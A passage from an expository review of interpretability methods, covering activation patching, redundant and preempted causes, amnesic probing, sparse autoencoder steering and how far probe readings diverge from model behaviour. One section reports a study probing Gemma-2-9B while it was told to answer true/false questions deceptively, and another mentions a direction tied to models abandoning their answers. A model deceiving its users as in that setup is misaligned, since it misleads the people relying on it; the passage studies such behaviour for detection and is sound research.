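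Yet the validation probe for the subject's number registers this push as an almost complete change from singular to plural, probably because, by the last layer, information about the subject's number is hard to separate from the choice of verb. The same may be true of BERT, where the validation probe identified the subject's number correctly 99.4% of the time and BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time. The probe could have done nearly as well just by detecting which verb BERT was about to choose. High completeness in the last layer may therefore mean only that the intervention changed the chosen verb form. A clearer test would alter a middle layer of a model like Llama and check whether a later pronoun also changes from "it" to "they".

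## Why interventions can miss causes and mix concepts

An audit like Canby and colleagues' checks whether an intervention changed the right property. But even an intervention that changes only that property can mislead if the model has a second source for the same information. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this and a related problem to the definition of a cause that most interpretability experiments rely on. Under that definition, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event E depends on C if E happens when C does and wouldn't have happened without C.

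Researchers often apply the definition to networks with activation patching. They run a model on "The managers", save the activation of one component, and insert it into a run on "The manager". If the model's preference shifts from "is" towards "are", the model's choice of verb depends on that component. A component can be a neuron, which is a single number in an activation vector. It can also be an attention head, one of the units in each transformer layer that move information between words.

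### When either of two causes is enough

Mueller argues that overdetermination affects any search that tests one component at a time. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If just one of them hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so by Lewis's test the shattering depends on neither throw.

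Suppose a model's output is y = A or B, and both components are active:

| Intervention | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and either one is enough to produce a behavior. A researcher who switches off A, restores it and then switches off B sees no change either time, and concludes that neither matters. If the researcher leaves A off while testing B, the behavior changes, and the researcher identifies B as a cause but not A. Starting with B identifies A instead, so the result depends on the order of testing.

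Networks can implement this function easily. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a version that needs only one non-linear unit:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. When both inputs are 1, ReLU receives −1, so its output is zero and stays zero if either input drops to 0. The paper tested this on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, and none of the three search methods it tried identified both heads.

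Real activations are graded, but this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each 0 or 1 and drive a third:

$$b = \sigma(6a_1 + 6a_2 - 3)$$

With both neurons off, $b$ is about 0.05. Either one alone raises it to 0.95, and both together raise it to almost 1. When both are on, switching one off lowers $b$ by only 0.05, even though that neuron raises it by 0.90 when the other is off. Most studies keep only components whose effect passes some threshold, so they could miss both neurons.

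In a related case, one cause takes over only when another fails. If Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, Billy's does nothing, but his would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. Researchers have found it in GPT-2 when the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output, and when researchers disable them, other heads copy it instead.

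When backup components take over for a disabled component, they usually restore only part of the lost effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study in which they restored about 70% of it. The disabled component then looks less than a third as important as it is, though researchers would probably still notice it. They wouldn't find the backups until they had disabled the original component.

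### Switching components on as well as off

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Noising takes an activation from a run on an altered input and inserts it into a normal run, which tests whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising inserts a normal activation into the altered run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the normal output. If both inputs are on in the normal run and off in the altered one, changing just one of them has these effects:

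| How the inputs combine | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | No change | Restores the output |
| A and B | Breaks the output | No change |
| A + B | Lowers the output | Raises the output |

Noising alone misses redundant causes, while denoising alone misses causes that work only together. Mueller recommends using both. When researchers have no matching pair of sentences, Mueller suggests they apply the same idea by switching a component off where it is active and on where it is inactive, and keep it if either change affects the behaviour.

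*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of patching to GPT-2 small. It classified a connection between components as an "or" connection if denoising found it but noising didn't. Removing one such connection hardly changed the output, but this partly follows from the definition, since noising had already missed the connection. The paper's comparison with an earlier map of the name-copying task is better evidence. Connections that fed the same "or" came almost entirely from components with the same function, while those that fed an "and" usually came from components with different functions.

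Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. He expects that causes with the same effect will often add up, so that each leaves a measurable trace. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 small has at least some redundant connections, but the count depends on their settings. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections are mislabelled as "and". Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two numbers about equal. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the same combination of tests.

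### Effects that do not carry through a chain

Mueller's second problem is that each event in a chain of causes can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

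A network can do the same with three activations:

$$b = 2a, \qquad c = b - 2a$$

Raising $a$ by 1 raises $b$ by 2, and raising $b$ by 1 while holding $a$ fixed raises $c$ by 1. But raising $a$ and letting the network run leaves $c$ unchanged, because the effect through $b$ and the direct effect of $a$ on $c$ cancel.

Suppose researchers show that the subject's grammatical number at layer 3 affects a feature at layer 6, and that this feature affects the verb. They can't conclude that the number at layer 3 affects the verb. To test that, they have to change the number at layer 3 and check whether the verb changes. Even if it doesn't, the number may still help to produce the feature.

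The inference is safe if every route from A to C runs through B and A can produce every value B can take. Mueller thinks single neurons or attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many of them influence the next layer at once and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. A whole layer's activations form a bottleneck, but it is hard to say what such a large unit represents.

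Mueller uses Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list, to show what can be missed when intermediate causes are ignored. An earlier study by Marks and colleagues had mapped the features behind this behaviour. The map contained a layer-3 feature that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found features for specific numbers at the lowest layer, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original search had left these out because it kept only features that affected the final prediction.

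However, the new search also found features for numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the sample contained many citations. Keeping every local cause would also make the map unreadable. Mueller therefore recommends searching with more varied data and testing the result on data that differs in controlled ways. He also advises researchers to treat each link as a claim about that link only. Researchers may need only the components that affect a model's output to prune or edit it, but they also need some of the intermediate ones to predict how it will generalise.

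Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, testing causes one at a time would systematically miss the more redundant kinds, and the resulting picture would be biased as well as incomplete. Any researchers who accept missing a few causes to keep the search manageable would then be accepting this bias too.

### What a null result after removal shows

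Amnesic probing removes directions from an activation instead of switching off components, and Mueller says it isn't obvious how his criticisms apply to such methods. Redundancy within a single activation vector is less of a problem for these methods. In the earlier example of two matching activations, setting one to zero leaves the other intact, but linear removal projects out the direction (1, 1), which sets both to zero. If the removal succeeds, the vector contains no linear copy of the property.

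Other copies can survive:

- Another position may hold the property, as Hao and Linzen found for grammatical number at layer 8 of BERT.
- The same vector may hold the property in a non-linear form that later layers can read, as probably happened in one of Rozanova and colleagues' models.
- An earlier layer may already have used its copy, which is one explanation Elazar and colleagues give for their null result on phrase boundaries.

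When removing a property's linear encoding from an activation has no effect, the model can produce the same output on those inputs without that encoding. This doesn't show that the model never uses the property, or even that it wasn't using the removed encoding, since it may have relied on another copy only after the removal.

A null result is more convincing if researchers also remove the property from every position, test several layers, and check that the same procedure changes the output for a property the model plainly needs. As another useful test, researchers can reverse the property's value, as Hao and Linzen did.

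Interventions that follow a probe's gradients can also miss copies of the information, even within one vector, because they change only what the probe reads. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) addresses this by adding dropout in front of the probe. Dropout hides a random part of the activation at each training step, so the probe has to learn to use all the copies. Interventions with these probes showed that question-answering models used syntactic information, which standard probes had not revealed. The model was the same in both cases, so the earlier null result was due to which copy the standard probe used.

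### How the choice of unit limits the search

Every intervention needs a unit to intervene on, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the field by this choice. A mediator is anything between a model's input and output that passes on an effect. Researchers measure its importance by its indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

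Here $m$ is a measure of the output for input $x$, such as the probability of "goes". The mediator $z$ has its natural value $z_1$ in the first run, and the researcher sets it to $z_2$ in the second. The formula applies to any $z$, but researchers can only compare the mediators they thought to try.

| Unit | How researchers find it | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Test each layer | Which of the layer's many kinds of information mattered |
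| Neuron | Test each neuron | Properties spread over several neurons |
| Attention head | Test each head | Separate functions within one head, and backup heads |
| Set of neurons | Search some of the combinations | Untested combinations, and properties that don't line up with neurons |
| Direction | Train a probe or another helper network | Properties that need several directions or a non-linear encoding |
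| Subspace (several directions) | Start from a hypothesis about what the model computes | Causes that nobody thought of |

Researchers can't test every set of neurons, because a vector of 768 numbers has $2^{768}$ subsets, more than $10^{231}$. Directions aren't limited to sets of neurons, but there are infinitely many of them, so researchers need an optimisation procedure to pick one. Mueller and colleagues point out that the weights defining such a direction aren't part of the original model. A probe's direction is therefore only a proposal about where to intervene.

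Interventions on different units of the same model can give opposite results. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with built-in logic units, one of which distinguishes function words like "the" from content words like "door". Switching off that unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because training had spread the distinction over many units. It recommends removing the direction these units share, which removes the distinction from all of them at once.

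A single direction can also be too small a unit. Mueller and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced and Monday lies on the horizontal axis. After the horizontal coordinate is removed, each day still has a different vertical coordinate, so a later non-linear layer could tell all seven apart.

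Choosing the right kind of unit won't help if the researcher labels it with the wrong variable. One team looked for a representation of black and white pieces in a network that plays the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network instead represents which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is. Methods that search without labels can find such unexpected variables, but they are mostly correlational, so researchers still have to intervene on the features to show that they matter.

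### Features that separate concepts but change several

Sparse autoencoders, the most popular of these unlabelled methods, rewrite each activation vector as a combination of learned features, only some of which are active at a time. An encoder computes the strength of every feature, and a decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per feature:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

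Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, and the $\lambda$ term penalises feature activity. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. They steer the model by setting a feature to a high value and passing the result through the later layers.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that distinguish between concepts also control those concepts separately. They used an artificial grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. They could also make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together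 more often. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, both small by current standards, and trained linear probes and several kinds of autoencoder on the activations.

By correlational measures, the concepts were well separated. To score a feature, they worked out how much it helps to predict each concept, scaled these contributions to sum to 1, and computed

$$D_i = 1 - H(P_i)$$

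where $H(P_i)$ is the entropy of the contributions, which is 0 if the feature helps with only one concept and 1 if it helps equally with all four. The autoencoders scored high on this measure, so most features responded to a single concept. The probes were nearly perfect on their own concept and at chance on the others. But each concept was usually spread over several features, and a simple classifier typically needed about ten of them before its performance levelled off.

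Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept, but not that it would change others. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how far every concept had moved. Their score for a feature is

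$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_{\text{others}} |\Delta|}$$

where $\Delta$ is a change in log-odds and the sum runs over the values of the other concepts. (Unlike Canby and colleagues' intervention selectivity, this ratio has no upper limit.) Independence reverses the comparison: it divides the effect of a concept's own feature by the summed effects of other concepts' features on it. These are the averages when the two chosen values were weakly correlated (0.1) or strongly correlated (0.9) in the training data:

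| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

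Top-K autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between pairs of activations. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the other concepts together moved more than three times as far as the target. Those concepts have seven to nine values in total, so each value moved roughly 40 to 50% as far as the target on average. A feature that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so steering did favour the target, but not by much. Some features were far more selective than average, scoring as high as 1.29.

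Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently make the scores worse, so correlation can't be the main explanation. Interactions between features can't be either, because when Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined change was almost exactly the sum of the separate changes, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. This is expected for SSAEs, which were steered in the same layer that the probes read, where a linear probe's responses have to add up. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which were steered in a middle layer.

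Two activations are enough to show how this can happen. Let $s$ be +1 for positive and −1 for negative sentiment, and let $d$ be +1 for science and −1 for news. Suppose that later layers compute

$$\text{sentiment score} = s, \qquad \text{domain score} = d + 0.5s$$

A feature that reads $s$ responds only to sentiment. On ordinary sentences, $0.5s$ is too small to reverse the sign of the domain score, so the sign is always right. But if a researcher sets $s$ to 5, the domain score for a news sentence becomes −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the model classifies it as science. The effects of changing $s$ and $d$ are also exactly additive. The effect of steering a feature depends on how later layers use that feature, whereas a correlational measure records what makes it respond.

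In the example, the side effect never changes the domain at ordinary values of $s$. Setting real features to five times their maximum, as the experiment did, may likewise exaggerate how much the model mixes concepts in normal use. The last-layer probes may also be unreliable on such extreme activations. Mueller and colleagues steered only autoencoder features, so they didn't test whether steering along a probe's direction would be more selective.

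They checked whether they had picked the wrong features. Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the last-layer probes made steering much stronger but slightly less selective, so choosing features by correlation doesn't fully explain the mixing.

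### Why interventions remain worth doing

Redundancy can hide an effect but can't create one, so if a clean intervention on the subject's number changes the verb, the encoding matters at that point, even if the model has other copies. Concept mixing threatens positive results because it makes the intervention less clean, but researchers can look for it by measuring several concepts at once. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, the correlational scores did not reveal the side effects, and only an intervention did.

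Mueller also considers other theories of causation and finds none that would serve better. Defining a cause as whatever regularly accompanies an effect would bring back the original problem with probes, which can detect properties that the model ignores. Many of the other theories were developed because it is often hard to observe what would have happened otherwise. A patient in a clinical trial, for example, can't both take a drug and not take it. But researchers can see what would have happened in a network by running it twice on the same input and changing only one activation.

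Researchers can also test small combinations of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible, though testing every subset isn't. For larger models, Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time. Mueller also suggests testing methods on small artificial networks with redundant causes built in. Researchers know every cause in these networks, so they can measure how many a method misses before using it on a model whose causes they don't know.

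## How far the probe and the model come apart

After a clean intervention, a researcher can record how the probe's reading changes and how the model's output changes. The scores built on the earlier tests each use at most one of these changes. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on two sets of labels, and control datasets compare probe accuracy on two models, so neither changes a trained model's activations. Amnesic probing compares the model's outputs before and after removing a property from its activations. Completeness and intervention selectivity compare probe readings before and after an intervention. Canby and colleagues also tracked BERT's verb choices, but as a separate average for each method.

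So none of these scores measures probe-model divergence, the extent to which a probe's reading and the model's behaviour respond to different things.

### Counting both responses

Researchers could measure divergence by making one intervention on each input and recording whether the probe's reading flips and whether the model's output flips. Suppose they take 1,000 sentences with singular subjects and alter BERT's activations to make the subject plural. The probe flips if it now reads "plural", and the output flips if BERT now prefers "go" to "goes". Here is an invented result:

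| | Output flips | Output stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flips | 120 | 600 | 720 |
| Probe stays | 30 | 250 | 280 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The probe flips on 72% of the sentences and the output on 15%. The output flips in 120 of the 720 sentences where the probe flips (16.7%), but this rate overstates the link because the output also flips in 30 of the 280 sentences where the probe doesn't (10.7%). If the two flips were unrelated, we would expect both to occur in 108 sentences, only 12 fewer than in the table.

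The separate rates, 72% for the probe's reading and 15% for the output, don't show how often both change on the same sentence. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 150 sentences. If it is 0, the output changes only where the probe's reading doesn't, and if it is 150, the output changes only where the reading does too.

In the 600 sentences where only the probe's prediction flips, later layers may not use the encoding that the probe reads, or they may get the same information from another copy. The change may also have been too small to overcome strong initial odds in favor of "goes". If the intervention cuts BERT's odds for "goes" from 100:1 to 3:1, the output has changed substantially even though "goes" is still more likely, so the change in odds is worth recording too.

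In the 30 sentences where only the output flips, BERT may use something that the probe misses, or the intervention may have damaged something else. *Refit the Probe*, a preprint from June 2026, reports that in one case deleting a probe's direction affected a pretrained model's behaviour without erasing the property. Repeating the count with random changes of the same size would show how many flips are due to general damage.

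The count also depends on the intervention. An attack that follows the probe's gradients is designed to flip the probe, so it tends to inflate the number of probe-only flips. A direction trained to change the output has the opposite bias. Replacing the activation with one from a real sentence about "boys" favours neither the probe nor the output, so it is the fairest choice when researchers have matching sentences.

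### Two responses to the same ablation

*Decodability is Not Causality*, a preprint from September 2026, comes closest to such a count because it records how the probe and the model each respond to the same ablations. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

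They split the activations into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked these in two ways. With $w$ as the probe's weights, $d_i$ as the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ as its activation, the two scores are

$$\text{probe alignment} = |w^\top d_i|, \qquad \text{model sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

where $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Chance would give fewer than one, but 88 of the probe's top features were still missing from the model's list. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

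The researchers then compared deleting features that were on both lists with deleting features that were only on the probe's list. In the headline result, deleting 54 shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs, while deleting probe-only features flipped 6%. Deleting 16 shared features flipped 13%. The difference was also smaller in the robustness checks. Over five resamples of the data, deleting shared features flipped 10.5% of outputs and deleting probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When the rankings came from one half of the statements and the test from the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The difference therefore seems real, but closer to a factor of 1.5 or 2 than to the headline factor of more than 4.

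A separate comparison of the two responses uses sets of 16 features. The probe shift is the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features deleted | Outputs flipped | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

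Deleting the best-aligned features changed the probe's score more than three times as much as deleting the shared ones, but flipped half as many of the model's outputs. On average, then, the probe and the model diverged. But the features in the top row affected both the probe and the model more than any other set did. The researchers chose these features by their contribution to the probe's score on real statements, which also depends on how active each feature is. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of outputs, so the model does depend on that direction, but a feature's alignment with the probe's weights is a poor guide to which parts of the direction matter.

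The flips are harder to interpret. In a run on 800 statements, Gemma answered "True" to 710 of them before the ablation, so its answers varied much less than the truth of the statements did. Deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The preprint attributes this to lost evidence for "True", but an ablation that only lowered the score for the word "True" would produce the same pattern.

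The table also averages each response over all the statements, so we can't tell from it whether the outputs flipped on the same statements where the probe moved most. The researchers could check this without a new experiment, since they computed both responses for every statement.

### Vectors that matter although probes read them poorly

The Gemma study deletes the information a probe reads. Activation patching copies a whole vector from one run into another, so it can also find information that the probe doesn't read.

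*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, an October 2025 preprint, compares patching with probing in a vision transformer that counts objects. The network divides an image into squares and computes a vector for each, plus a CLS vector that collects information about the whole image and is used to produce the answer. The researchers trained the network on images of one to ten black shapes until it made no mistakes, then trained linear probes to read the count from individual vectors.

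In their most interesting test, one image shows a square and a rectangle, and the other shows only the square. In the middle layers, patching the square's vector from the first image into the run on the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, and patching it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square was in both images, so its vector must have carried information about the rest of the image. But probes on such vectors passed 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where patching no longer had any effect. Probes on the CLS vector reached about 90% from the middle layers on, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

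Part of this mismatch follows from the design of the network. After the last layer, the answer depends only on the CLS vector, so the information a probe finds in the final object vectors can't affect it, however accurate the probe is.

In the middle layers, the more surprising case, the probes may be less wrong than they first appear. When the researchers copied the rectangle's vector from an image of three objects into an image of one, the answer rose to 2 and never to 3. They report the same pattern in all 20 image pairs they patched. The vector apparently carried a vague signal of "more objects" rather than the exact count, and a probe for the exact count will score poorly on such a signal. The probe and the patch therefore tested somewhat different properties, and a probe for "more than one object" would make a fairer comparison.

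### How well probe directions steer

In both of these studies, a probe's accuracy did not match a vector's effect on behaviour, but this doesn't mean that probe directions are usually useless for changing behaviour. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested how well such directions change behaviour on 29 grammatical tasks in nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small and old, but few studies have compared so many tasks.

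Take "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The researchers ran the model on the first sentence and changed its activation $h_b$ along one direction $a$ of length 1, so that it matched the activation $h_s$ from the second sentence in that direction:

$$h_b' = h_b + (a^\top h_s - a^\top h_b)\,a$$

They scored the result by how far the odds moved from "is" to "are". With $p$ for the probabilities before the change and $p'$ for those after it, the score is

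$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

They compared several ways to find $a$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction to change the output. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier, and the difference between averages are at opposite ends of the family that Sadeghi and Becker later studied. The last two columns show each method's effect minus its effect on a control task, which replaces the two correct words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give".

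| Model | DAS | Probe | Difference of averages | LDA | Random | DAS minus control | Probe minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

A score of 3.66 means that the probe's direction typically multiplied the odds of the other word by about 39, while a random direction hardly changed them. Probe directions therefore often overlap with something the model uses. DAS had much larger effects, but it could also make a model produce "dog" and "give", and it had effects even in a newly initialised network. After subtracting effects on the control task, the probe scored higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

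LDA barely beat random directions, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for classifying aren't the best for steering. But with only 400 training examples per task, LDA's estimate of how the activations vary may also have been poor.

The probe's scores are somewhat inflated because Arora and colleagues used the position in each layer where the direction worked best. The scores are also averages of changes in odds, not counts of how often the more likely word changed. If a model gives "is" 100 times the probability of "are", multiplying the odds of "are" by 39 still leaves "is" more likely.

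The size of the gap also depends on the property. In their November 2026 preprint, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the most accurate probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference between averages, but for sentiment it had 99 to 111%. The models and the method were the same, so a gap measured on one property is little help in predicting the gap on another.

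Some weak effects may come from weak probes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (preprint, November 2026) reports the effects of deleting directions associated with models giving up their answers. Deleting the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while deleting the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. These three results come from three different models, so they don't establish a threshold. But the score of 0.632 was statistically significant, so significance alone is weak evidence that researchers can use a probe's direction to steer a model.

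Most of these studies ask only whether the output changed, but a stricter test would ask whether it changed by the right amount. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), another November preprint, does this with an intervention loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{y} - g(f + \delta f) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researcher shifts the represented value of a property $f$ by $\delta f$ and compares the network's new output $\tilde{y}$ with $g(f + \delta f)$, the output that the shift should produce. If $g$ doubles its input, for example, raising $f$ from 3 to 4 should raise the output from 6 to 8. If the output is only 6.1, the loss is the squared difference, 3.61. The preprint calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily but changing it has almost no effect, and concludes that probes trained without regularisation favour such directions. Because the loss compares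 two outputs on every input, researchers could easily report it alongside a joint count. But they need to know $g$ to calculate it, and they rarely do for a language model's behaviour.

### The same intervention in two models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a preprint from November, tried a similar intervention on several models trained on both text and images. They took the direction between a model's average representation of text and its average representation of images, then projected it out while the model solved problems given only in words. They expected tasks that invite spatial imagery to suffer more than logical ones:

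$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{logic}} - \Delta_{\text{spatial}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a change in accuracy. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following directions on a grid fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6, which gives a score of 33.2.

BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images. A probe along the direction from the understanding path reached an accuracy of 0.73, but removing that direction gave a score of −7.3, which Zhang and colleagues count as no selective effect. In another set-up the score was −10.9, also not significant. Removing the corresponding direction from the generation path gave a score of 16.8, so the model can respond to this kind of intervention.

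A score near zero can mean that the model ignores the direction, or that removing the direction hurt both kinds of task equally. The second explanation is a serious possibility in BAGEL's understanding path, where the direction almost coincides with the one along which the activations vary most. An accuracy of 0.73 is also modest, and the direction is a difference between averages rather than a trained probe. The comparison with Chameleon is therefore only a loose test of how little a model can use a direction that a probe reads accurately.

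The method can easily miss an effect. In Chameleon-30B, a larger version of Chameleon, the first estimates of the direction had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the direction again from real images passed through the model's usual input process, removing it gave a score of 33.2. The model was the same, so the earlier null results came from the first estimates.

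### Do readable directions gain influence during training?

If models first learn to represent a property and only later learn to use it, the divergence between probe and model should shrink during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, a September preprint, Xun (2026) looked for this in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each of eight points in training, Xun trained new probes for four families of tasks, added each probe's direction to the model's activations, and measured the change in the model's score for the right answer.

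The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last point. Steering had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That improvement had disappeared by step 16,000.

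Xun interprets this as a lasting delay between when the probe can read the information and when the model uses it. The results fit at least as well with the probe reading something that the model never uses. A probe that is nearly perfect after less than 1% of training may be picking up a simple feature of the input, and probing an untrained copy of each model would help to check this. Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 units in the ordering analysis, but this adds little evidence because the analysis includes only units whose milestones come in the expected order.

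The count of 43 also makes the steering results look clearer than they are. About two of the 48 combinations would pass the significance threshold by chance. In the two largest models, random directions typically changed the score by about 0.03, more than the largest effect of any probe direction in the study (0.016), so a small real effect would be hard to detect there. Finally, the study averages signed changes over inputs, so if steering helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half, the average is zero.

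Xun had fixed the hypotheses and decision rules in advance, and the results for both main hypotheses, about model size and training time, were indeterminate. A replication on two OLMo-2 models showed a similar pattern, but under the rules it counted only as weak evidence. The study therefore doesn't establish when, or whether, a model starts to use a direction that a probe can read.

### Subtracting one score from the other

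Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, a preprint from October, propose a single number for the difference between what a probe finds and what an intervention can change. They call it the Representation–Intervention Gap (RIG):

$$\text{RIG} = \hat{\pi} - \hat{\iota}$$

$\hat{\pi}$ is the probe's accuracy above chance, and $\hat{\iota}$ is the normalised effect of an intervention on a task. Both run from 0 to 1, so the index runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that a property is easy to decode but the intervention barely affects behaviour. A negative value means the reverse, as with the middle-layer vectors in the counting network.

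The main problem is that the two terms have different scales, and the definition doesn't fix what counts as an effect of 1. Suppose the probe in the invented example is 95% accurate on a balanced task, which puts it 0.9 of the way from chance to perfect. The intervention flips 15% of outputs, so the index could be 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. But if replacing the entire activation flips only 20% of outputs, a researcher could reasonably treat that as the largest possible effect. Then $\hat{\iota}$ is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, and the index falls to 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, even though the probe, the model and the intervention are the same.

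The index also discards information that a joint count would keep. It would be 0.75 whether all or none of the 150 output flips coincided with probe flips, because $\hat{\pi}$ describes the probe before the intervention, not its response to it. A property with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 also gets the same index as one with scores of 0.5 and 0, although the model clearly responds to the first property and not to the second. Reporting both terms separately would avoid this second problem.

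Hsieh and Lian's own case study doesn't really test the index, because they didn't train a probe. In nine multilingual models, they compared the activations for Yami, an endangered Austronesian language from an island off Taiwan, with those for 11 other languages. In every model, the three languages most similar to Yami were Austronesian, although similarity also depended heavily on how much text exists in each language.

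They trained the models further on Yami translation instead of altering activations. Training could update a small set of neurons that seemed specific to a language in one version, and an equally large random set in another. When trained and tested on Yami and Chinese, the first version scored 0.29 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. Training could also freely update the attention layers in both versions, which may have hidden a difference.

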